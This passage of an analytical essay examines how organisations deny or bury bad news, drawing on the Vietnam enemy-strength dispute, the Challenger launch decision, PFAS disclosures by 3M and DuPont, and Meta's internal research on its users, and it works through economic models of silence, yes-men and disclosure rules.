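and if feelings matter neither too little nor too much. In the example the condition is 2 < 8, and the weight on feelings has to lie between about 0.19 and 0.30. The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues in denial do to each person. So the most vulnerable groups are those whose members' fortunes are closely tied together, working on something that usually succeeds but is disastrous when it fails. Bénabou also showed that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, because a boss's mistakes hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt the boss.

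Bénabou drew on experiments in which people learned how they ranked for intelligence or looks. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, but not when the ranks were random and so had no bearing on them. Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis also suggests that insiders believed their own optimism. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the market. But when Bénabou was writing, nobody had formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm. Bénabou's model shows that reasonable people who all hear the same bad news can end up denying it together, but finding out whether a particular organisation did so requires examining its records.

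### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The US military command in Vietnam (MACV) has unusually full records. In 1967, MACV and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disagreed about how many enemy soldiers were in South Vietnam. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history written for the agency, follows the dispute through its files.

MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland, needed to show progress. His staff predicted that the enemy would soon be losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. A higher count of enemy troops would have cast doubt on that prediction, even if it only corrected an earlier undercount.

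Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the count was badly wrong. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, the official estimate for one province, Phu Yen, was 1,400 Communists, while the Viet Cong, the Communist forces in the South, listed 11,000 members there. In August 1966 Adams circulated a memorandum arguing that the estimates for the whole country could be off by as many as 200,000. Many colleagues agreed that the estimates were much too low, although few put the number as high as he did.

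| Date | Estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | Agreed by the US intelligence agencies | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA | About 500,000, possibly more |
| September 1967 | Compromise between MACV and the CIA | 249,000, with no figure for irregulars |
| November 1967 | Agreed by the US intelligence agencies | 188,000 to 208,000, with no figure for irregulars |

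Most of the gap came from irregulars, such as part-time guerrillas and village self-defence groups. MACV put them at 112,760, a figure it had not changed for more than eighteen months. George Allen, a CIA analyst who sided with Adams, said the number came from a guess his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962.

MACV's officers gave some reasonable arguments for leaving irregulars out of the total. The groups were hard to classify, the evidence about them was thin, and MACV thought they did little of the fighting. But senior officials also gave political reasons. Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned in August 1967 that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher number. Robert Komer, the civilian who ran the rural development programme under Westmoreland, objected that counting the irregulars would give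 "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

In September 1967 the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, sent his adviser George Carver to Saigon to agree on a figure for enemy strength with MACV, the US military command there. Carver cabled back that MACV's officers seemed to be under orders not to go above 300,000. After three days of argument, he accepted a lower total that included no number for the irregulars. Helms later said that it hadn't mattered to him which figures they agreed on. The estimate sent to the president in November was almost 100,000 lower than the previous year's. Its text explained that the categories had changed and that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater than the total, but the low figures were at the front. MACV told the press that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000.

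Some of those involved knew the official count was too low. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the section that did MACV's counting, told Allen in July 1967 that he agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within the command's total. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in Saigon, admitted to Allen years later that he had never believed it. Allen was a party to the dispute, so his accounts of private conversations call for some caution, but Hawkins later testified in court that the limit was political. In this report's terms, officers who knew the count was too low and sent it up anyway were blocking a finding.

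Westmoreland may have been more sincere. He denied deceiving anyone and sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused him of it. He dropped the case in 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

Staw's explanation fits MACV fairly well, since the command was judging the results of its own strategy, but it fits Robert McNamara poorly. As secretary of defense, McNamara had done as much as anyone to expand the war, yet in 1966 he asked the CIA for a private assessment of the enemy's will to continue, and in April 1967 for regular estimates of enemy strength, independent of the military's.

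Bénabou's model may apply better to the White House, where officials' reputations all depended on the same war. Allen recalled that Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked him more than once whose side he was on. In September 1967 Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments. Helms sent one with a note warning that it did not give a true picture of the war. By Allen's account, Rostow removed the note before passing the list to President Lyndon Johnson.

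### What the Tet offensive did and did not prove

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. Two months earlier, Westmoreland had told an audience in Washington that the enemy's strength was steadily declining. The attacks vindicated the people who had doubted such claims and did lasting damage to the administration's credibility.

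The Tet Offensive did not show how many enemy soldiers there were, because roughly 80,000 took part in the first attacks and even the lowest 1967 estimate allowed for that many. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to keep up the offensive showed that the agreed figures had been "essentially in the right ball park". This isn't convincing, because the attackers had heavy losses, and a large force of part-time villagers might be of little use in a sustained campaign. Ford noted that local and irregular forces played a large part in the offensive, which weakened MACV's argument that irregulars hardly mattered.

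The CIA's more accurate count did not protect it from surprise. On 8 December 1967 its Saigon office warned that the coming offensive would probably decide the future direction of the war. A week later Carver, who had given way to MACV over the numbers three months earlier, told the White House that the warning rested on questionable assumptions and did not represent the agency's considered view.

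Adams accused military intelligence in a 1975 *Harper's* article of deliberately underestimating the enemy. The trial over the documentary brought out a huge amount of information, according to the historian Edwin Moïse, whose book *The Myths of Tet* (2017) covers the dispute at length. The trial didn't end the argument, partly because documents can't settle who should count as an enemy soldier. A villager who plants a mine once a month endangers patrols but can't join an attack on Saigon the way a regular battalion can. There were also doubts about the method. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate, called the evidence for the higher total "spongy".

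Adams was almost certainly right that MACV's figure for irregulars was much too low and rested on little evidence. His total of 600,000 is less certain, since CIA estimators who agreed with him about MACV's figure did not accept his highest totals. Ford, a former CIA officer who thought the agency's analysts had been more accurate than the military, still rejected Adams's later portrayal of himself as a lone voice.

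### The reversed-result test

Smith might have had fair doubts about weak evidence, or he might have been looking for a reason to accept a convenient number. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the doubter would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed the other way.

Suppose the heater executive dismisses the engineer's first test, in which two switches stuck, because twenty heaters are too few to prove anything. If none had stuck, he would probably have launched without objecting to the sample size. Yet that result would have been weaker evidence that the switches were safe than two stuck switches were that they were faulty. If one switch in ten were faulty, all twenty heaters would still pass about 12% of the time. If only one in a hundred were faulty, two or more would stick less than 2% of the time. Merck's response to a trial of its painkiller Vioxx also raises the question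 of whether the company would have examined a welcome result as critically. When patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking the comparison drug, Merck suggested that the comparison drug had protected the other patients.

The military applied its standard of evidence inconsistently in 1967. In September MACV had insisted that the evidence on irregulars was too poor to support a number. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's public affairs chief circulated a draft press statement announcing that irregular strength was down, although evidence too poor for a count was also too poor to show a decline. Carver protested the draft.

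People can have honest reasons for treating good and bad news differently. Surprising results deserve more checking than expected ones because they are more likely to come from a mistake in the test. If a switch has worked in a million heaters and then fails in half of a small batch, a sensible engineer checks the test equipment first. A fair test of bias is therefore whether the same person would check an equally surprising favourable result as hard. And since missing a real fault usually does more harm than investigating a false one, good news about a safety switch often deserves the harder check.

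Nobody can observe how a leader would have reacted to a result he never got, so the next best evidence is how he treated favourable results of similar quality in the past. It also helps to have people judge a test's method before they see its result, or to ask doubters what evidence would change their minds. In Saigon, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, General Phillip Davidson, told Carver that MACV's figures were its "final offer, not subject to discussion". A doubter who takes that position has stopped weighing evidence, even if his original objections were good.

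## Warnings that never reach the decision

Leaders can discount only the results that reach them, and some may not. Suppose the engineer's results at the heater company have to pass through three managers to reach the executive, and each manager passes on a bad result intact 80% of the time. Only about half of the bad results then reach the executive intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), even though each manager passes on most of them.

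### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists call people's reluctance to deliver bad news the *MUM effect*, short for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970 after an experiment described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Participants who thought they had come to compare deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once, because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. Then Lester walked in. Nine participants gave him the full message straight away when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. People with bad news more often told him to call home without saying what kind of news it was. The two groups said they felt equally responsible for telling him.

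The participants had not caused Lester's bad news and had nothing obvious to fear from him. People can hold back bad news even from a stranger they never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (Levine and Frank, 1979) describes an experiment in which postcards were left on public transport in five European cities as if lost. When the news was important, finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, except in Madrid.

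Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. When Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results, the participants were slower to deliver bad results only if they thought the recipient could see them doing it. That suggests they wanted to look sympathetic. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend wanted to know it. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 out of 7 for a failing score and 2.3 for a pass, and was mostly linked to a fear of upsetting the friend. But these students were only imagining a conversation with a friend. An engineer with bad news for an executive probably worries more about being blamed.

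Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility about how they reported to their supervisors. According to The Decision Lab, employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive said they distorted information less. Trust may make people more honest, but honest reporting may also improve their relations with their supervisors.

### Organisational silence

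Reluctance to speak up can also become a habit across a whole workforce. Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) uses the term for employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they said that employees tend to believe speaking up will bring trouble and won't change anything.

In interviews with MBA students who had jobs, 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. In a separate survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Frances Milliken and two colleagues later interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had kept quiet about some concern, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015). The third most common reason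 for staying quiet was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. These figures show that silence is common, but not how many important warnings it stops.

This kind of silence is hard to correct because, when nobody objects, employees never find out whether the boss would have listened, and the boss may mistake their silence for agreement.

### When agreeing with the boss pays

Staff may also tell a manager what he already thinks because their pay depends on it. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies firms where supervisors judge performance subjectively. A supervisor who can't tell whether a report is correct may compare it with his own opinion, which gives the worker a reason to agree with him.

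In a simplified version, the heater switch is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The manager has looked into it briefly, and his opinion is right 70% of the time. If the engineer runs a proper test, her result is right 80% of the time; otherwise she can only guess. Nobody will know the truth for months, so the manager pays her a bonus if her report matches his opinion.

This works well as long as she doesn't know what he thinks. Her test result matches his opinion when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A guess would match only 50% of the time, so she does better if she runs the test and reports the result honestly.

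If the manager remarks over lunch that the switch is probably fine and her test then finds a fault, her best choice depends on how well such remarks reflect his real opinion.

| How often his remarks match his opinion | Chance of a bonus if she reports the fault | Chance of a bonus if she reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 70% | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | 15% | 85% |

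Once the manager's remarks are more than 62% reliable, the engineer does better by repeating his opinion whatever her test finds, so she has no reason to run the test. If his remarks are 90% reliable, her reports are right only 66% of the time. The manager may not notice that she is echoing him. If they both say that the switch is sound, and he thinks she reached that view independently, he should be 90% sure of it, but the real probability is still 70%.

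The company could pay her a flat salary instead. She could then be honest without losing pay, but she would have no financial reason to run the test. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to keep their workers honest by giving up incentive pay. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. A simpler remedy in the example is for the manager to keep his opinion to himself until he has read the report.

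### How O-ring damage became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault back almost a decade.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open when it should have closed it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos objecting to the design, and his branch chief signed them in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot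 gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", but the Commission found no reply to either memo.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring could stop working as pressure rose | Reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
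| February 1984 | Erosion of two more primary rings | Accepted a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, since a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches still sealed |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Kept flying |
| Mid-1985 | A backup ring had eroded, so the primary ring had failed | Imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

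Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the booster's O-rings. As the damage grew, they increased the amount they considered acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers found something the design did not allow for, studied it, and concluded that there was enough margin to fly. After a safe flight, they expected that amount of damage and compared the next surprise with it instead of with the original design. Each step could look reasonable to people following the procedures. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that the booster project did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies never picked it up.

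A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if every launch had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 29% of the time.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall to about 20°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Rubber hardens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

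Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem that evening in a long telephone conference, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the rings reached 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed his reasoning. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

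Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers who had objected. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

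Boisjoly later explained that he had already done all he could and that managers had the right to decide. But the people at Marshall had not heard the argument inside Thiokol, so they could take the silence for agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay.

Hardy and Mulloy had made their views clear before Thiokol's managers went off to talk, much as the heater manager had made his clear over lunch. Lund recalled that Hardy's remark made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said such comments made little difference to him.

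The warning then had to go from Marshall to the people who ran the launch. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had advised him that evening to tell Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to. At about 11.30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but apparently did not mention the O-rings.

Nobody told Aldrich about Thiokol's objections before the launch. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA and Aldrich's superior in the launch chain, did not hear about them either, and neither did Gene Thomas, the launch director, or Richard Smith, who ran the Kennedy Space Center. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it, but he was outside the launch chain and did not pass it on. Thomas said he would not have launched if he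 had received the information about temperature. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

The Rogers Commission found that a booster joint had failed because hot gas destroyed its seals, the kind of failure the engineers had warned about.

### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time his team had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were not ready, and couldn't. He said he noticed the change only days later. Boisjoly described the change the same way.

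The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the data are consistent with a chance of failure anywhere between 1% and 20%. An engineer cannot prove from these data that the launch is safe or that it is unsafe, so the shuttle stays on the ground if she has to prove it is safe and flies if she has to prove it is not.

Mulloy had some reasonable objections. 53°F was only the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and nobody knew at what temperature the O-rings would fail. Soot had also got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F. He thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern, although he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber. Testers at OpenAI could be similarly vague when they said a model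 felt slightly off.

Proof of safety cannot be an absolute requirement, because it would stop any flight that went beyond past experience. But Thiokol had first suggested that day waiting until noon or the afternoon. A short delay matters little compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, so weak evidence should have been enough to justify one.

### The flights left off the chart

The evidence was stronger than the people on the call realised. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a reanalysis of the earlier flights, whose introduction Cherry reprinted in *Challenger*. One set of data discussed on the call covered only the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in the joints between segments.

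| Joint temperature (°F) | 53 | 57 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged O-rings | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The coldest flight had the most damage and the warmest had the second most, so there seemed to be no clear trend. The four flights below 65°F averaged 1.5 damaged rings, and the three above it averaged 1.3. Cherry wondered whether people would have seen the pattern if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

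The analysts had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. But a chart of damaged flights alone cannot show whether cold made damage more likely. All 16 undamaged flights with recovered boosters had launched at 66°F or above. So all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

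That calculation uses a cut-off picked after looking at the data, so it somewhat exaggerates the evidence. Another possible cause of the damage is the air pressure NASA used to check the joints for leaks. NASA raised it in 1984, which may have made holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after the change. But even among the 15 flights from then on, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

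Dalal and his colleagues used regression, which needs no cut-off, and found strong evidence that temperature mattered. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. The 13% is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31°F. But by these estimates, waiting until it was 60°F would have removed most of the risk.

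This part of the warning could get lost without anyone hiding it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch reached the right conclusion, but their chart was misleading. NASA was also unreceptive to statistical arguments. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to calculating the probability of accidents and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything".

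### Whether the managers knew the risk

Vaughan thought that managers sincerely believed the joint was safe enough, because years of reviews had taught them to see the damage as an acceptable risk. She rejected the view that they knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to the schedule. But according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed managers at both NASA and the contractor, who "had known (or should have known)" about the danger in the joints. Those are different accusations, and Vaughan's account is compatible with the second.

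The argument that the launch was a knowing gamble rests partly on motive. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mentions a claim that they were worried about their bid for a new booster contract, but also notes that nobody proved the rumours of political pressure to launch. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering that ended in a judgement call.

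The Commission found from testimony and letters of the time that Marshall's managers thought there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice also suggests that he wasn't determined to fly whatever the danger. But Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem from the flight reviews, and the Commission found that the reviews for this flight did not mention it.

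Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident well, but it is less convincing about the last night. By then a contractor had formally advised against launching, which was not routine. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that he would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off. Mulloy replied that he had passed the matter up, since his manager, Reinartz, had been on the call and Mulloy had told Lucas at 5 a.m. When William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked why he had not told Aldrich, Mulloy said that the launch broke no rule and that his level had already resolved the issue.

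Managers can sincerely believe that a joint is safe and still keep an argument about it from their superiors. Reinartz may have said nothing because he thought the matter was closed, which would be an error of judgement, or because he wanted to protect the launch date, which would be blocking a finding. His testimony does not settle which, but Lovingood had heard the same first call from Thiokol and thought that Aldrich should know.

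## Legal reasons not to know

An organisation can also avoid producing a worrying result, and its lawyers may see good reasons to advise this. Suppose the heater engineer asks for her two hundred extra heaters, and this time the executive consults the company's lawyer before answering. The lawyer warns him that if the switch sticks in twenty of them and the company sells the heater anyway, an injured customer will show that result to a jury.

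### How knowledge adds to liability

In the United States, someone who sues a manufacturer for negligence generally has to show that the company knew of the danger or should have known. Evidence that it did know makes this easier to show and can also lead to punitive damages, which a jury adds to the compensation when a defendant has consciously disregarded a risk. Punitive damages can be several times the compensation. In December 2016 a federal jury in Ohio ordered the chemical company DuPont to pay $2 million in compensation to Kenneth Vigneron, who had developed testicular cancer after drinking contaminated water. In January 2017 it added $10.5 million in punitive damages.

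Knowledge can also create a duty to report, so a company may have a legal reason not to run tests that could reveal a problem. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a dangerous defect. Drug companies must report animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people in their trials.

### From privileged memos to cancelled studies

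The mildest response is to have the company's lawyer commission the test. American courts protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, so the lawyer can mark the report as legal advice and resist handing it over. The protection lapses if the company used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. It also doesn't cover the underlying facts, but a customer's lawyer will find it hard to ask about a test she doesn't know about.

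The company can also control what people write down. The engineer might have to write "variation in switch performance" instead of "dangerous failure", or her manager might ask her to give the results by telephone. In 1985 Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, proposed clearing scientific papers out of the research files as "deadwood", and suggested that nobody make notes or lists.

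A narrower study is harder to criticise. The engineer could test only new heaters, at room temperature, for one hour. Every number in her report would be correct, but the company still wouldn't know what happens to an old heater overnight. Or the executive could stop the study after the first forty heaters, so that the company could dismiss any result because the sample was small.

All of these practices can be innocent, because companies need legal advice about defects, engineers write careless emails, and budgets run out. Lawyers' involvement is more suspicious when they decide what gets studied as well as advising on the findings. Judge Gladys Kessler found in her 2006 tobacco ruling that the industry's lawyers had told scientists which research they should and should not do.

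### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how the obvious remedy, making companies disclose whatever they find, could backfire. In the earlier model of silent heater companies, a fixed share of companies had results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each company chooses whether to pay for a test, knowing whether it will have to disclose the result.

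One of their examples works for heaters if we scale up the numbers. Each company has 1,000 potential customers. A heater is worth $50 to 900 of them and $70 to the other 100. The average harm to an owner is either $40 or $60, with a 75% chance that it is $60, and the owner bears that cost. The heater costs nothing to make. A test that reveals the average harm costs $2,000 at half of the companies and $10,000 at the rest.

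Suppose first that companies must disclose their results. Without a test, customers expect $55 of harm, so only the keenest 100 buy, at $15 each, and the company earns $1,500. If a test shows $40 of harm, the company can sell to all 1,000 customers at $10 each and earn $10,000. If it shows $60, only the keenest 100 buy, at $10 each, and the company earns $1,000. With a test, the company earns $3,250 on average, which is $1,750 more than without one, so no company pays $2,000 for the test.

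If disclosure is voluntary, companies with bad results say nothing. Customers then expect more harm from a silent company's heater, about $57, so its price drops to $12.86. But a company with a bad result now also gets $12.86 instead of $10.

| | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a test | $1,500 | $1,286 |
| Average earnings with a test, before paying for it | $3,250 | $3,464 |
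| Value of the test to the company | $1,750 | $2,179 |
| Does a company test if it costs $2,000? | No | Yes |
| Average net benefit to society per company | $1,500 | $1,625 |

Voluntary disclosure does slightly better because some tests show that a heater is safer than customers thought, and another 900 people can then buy it. But customers of a company that stays silent about a bad result do worse, because they pay $12.86 for a heater worth only $10 to them after subtracting the harm.

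The result depends on the numbers. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the chance of the higher harm is 20% instead of 75%. The cheaper test is then worth buying under either rule, and compulsory disclosure gives the better result, $7,900 against $7,000. The examples prove that either rule can be better, but not which is better for real heaters or chemicals.

Disclosure would matter less under strict liability, a rule that makes companies pay for all the harm they cause. Customers could then ignore the risk, and a company would want to know the risk to set its price. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts hold a company responsible for failing to find out about a risk.

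Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to learn whether its product is dangerous. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million to cover a company that doesn't know whether its heater is safe. If the company tests the heater, the premium is equally likely to fall to $400,000 because the heater is safe or rise to $1.6 million because it is dangerous. The average premium is the same with or without the test, so a risk-averse company may prefer not to find out, unless the knowledge would help it prevent enough accidents.

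### Requiring the test as well

A company can't escape a duty to disclose by staying ignorant if it also has a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell accepted this and said compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing. In the first example, if only the companies with cheap tests have to run them and publish the results, the average benefit is $1,625, the same as under voluntary disclosure, and nobody overpays for a heater with a known fault. But making every company test turns that benefit into an average loss of $2,250, because half of them have to spend $10,000.

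Regulators need to know which tests are worth requiring, and they often don't. Polinsky and Shavell noted that American bicycle manufacturers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had a more serious gap. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA could also require tests, but it first had to go through a slow rule-making process and show that the chemical might be hazardous or that exposure to it was substantial, which often required data it didn't have. In 2016, Congress let the agency order tests directly.

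### What 3M and DuPont measured

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and barely break down in nature. 3M made one of them, PFOS, and used related compounds in its Scotchgard fabric protector. It also sold another, PFOA, to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia.

| Date | Company | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3M | Monkeys died after high doses of PFOS |
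| 1981 | DuPont | PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her unborn child |
| 1984 | DuPont | PFOA was in tap water from communities near the plant |
| 1991 | DuPont | One local water supply had about three times the company's own guideline level |
| 1997 | 3M | PFOS was in samples from American blood banks |

3M told the EPA about the blood-bank results in 1998. In May 2000, under pressure from the agency, 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS and related chemicals, while maintaining that its products were safe. DuPont did not report the 1981 result. The EPA learned of it twenty years later from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing the company.

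DuPont argued that it had no duty to report its information because it did not show a substantial risk. In 2005 it settled with the EPA for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects, without admitting liability. In 2006 3M paid about $1.5 million over a long list of reporting violations that it had disclosed after an audit. Later settlements were much larger. DuPont and companies descended from it agreed to pay $671 million in 2017 to people living near the plant and $1.185 billion in 2023 to water suppliers across the country. 3M also settled with water suppliers in 2023, for at least $10.3 billion. DuPont's settlement with the EPA came to less than 1% of the later settlements, which leaves a company little financial reason to report early if it thinks the evidence may never come out.

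Later research vindicated the concern about PFOA. A settlement with local residents paid for three independent epidemiologists to study about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 they reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont could not have known all of this in 1981. By then it had shown that PFOA reached an unborn child, but not that the chemical caused disease.

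PFAS is mostly a case of concealment, because the companies ran the tests. DuPont kept measuring after section 8(e) took effect in 1977, so the duty to report did not entirely stop it from looking. Companies that expect to get away with silence have no reason to avoid finding out. 3M may have practised some strategic ignorance. Kris Hansen, the chemist who found PFOS in the blood-bank samples, told the journalist Sharon Lerner in 2024 that after she presented her work to the chief executive, managers largely confined her to analysing samples for other people's studies. 3M has said that it published many of its findings on PFAS in scientific journals from the 1980s onwards.

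### Meta's research on its users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. On a 2019 slide about Instagram, which the company owns, its researchers had written: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. On 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Meta also said that the research could not establish cause. These are fair criticisms of how people read the slide, but the survey still found one issue on which Instagram seemed to do more harm than good. To establish cause, the company would have to take some people off its platforms and see how they felt.

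In 2020, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. American school districts suing Meta described the study in court filings. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The study also covered Instagram, according to a Reuters report carried by MTV Lebanon. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

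*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (The National, 2025) reported that Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, said Project Mercury began with a pilot to see whether its design could overcome this problem, and the study stopped because it couldn't. But some staff rejected the explanation that negative media coverage had influenced the results, according to Fast Company's account of the filings.

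Stone's objection is valid, since participants in such an experiment always know whether they have quit Facebook. It would apply equally to a study in which quitting made people feel worse, and it is impossible to say whether Meta would have abandoned that one too. Academic studies with the same weakness have found similar results. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in well-being. In a much larger experiment around the 2020 election, published in 2025, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04. An effect of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile.

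This makes Project Mercury's result more believable, but it doesn't show that the platforms cause serious harm to teenagers, because the later experiments studied adults and found small effects. Meta also cooperated with the 2020 experiment and let outside academics publish the results, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of preventing such research.

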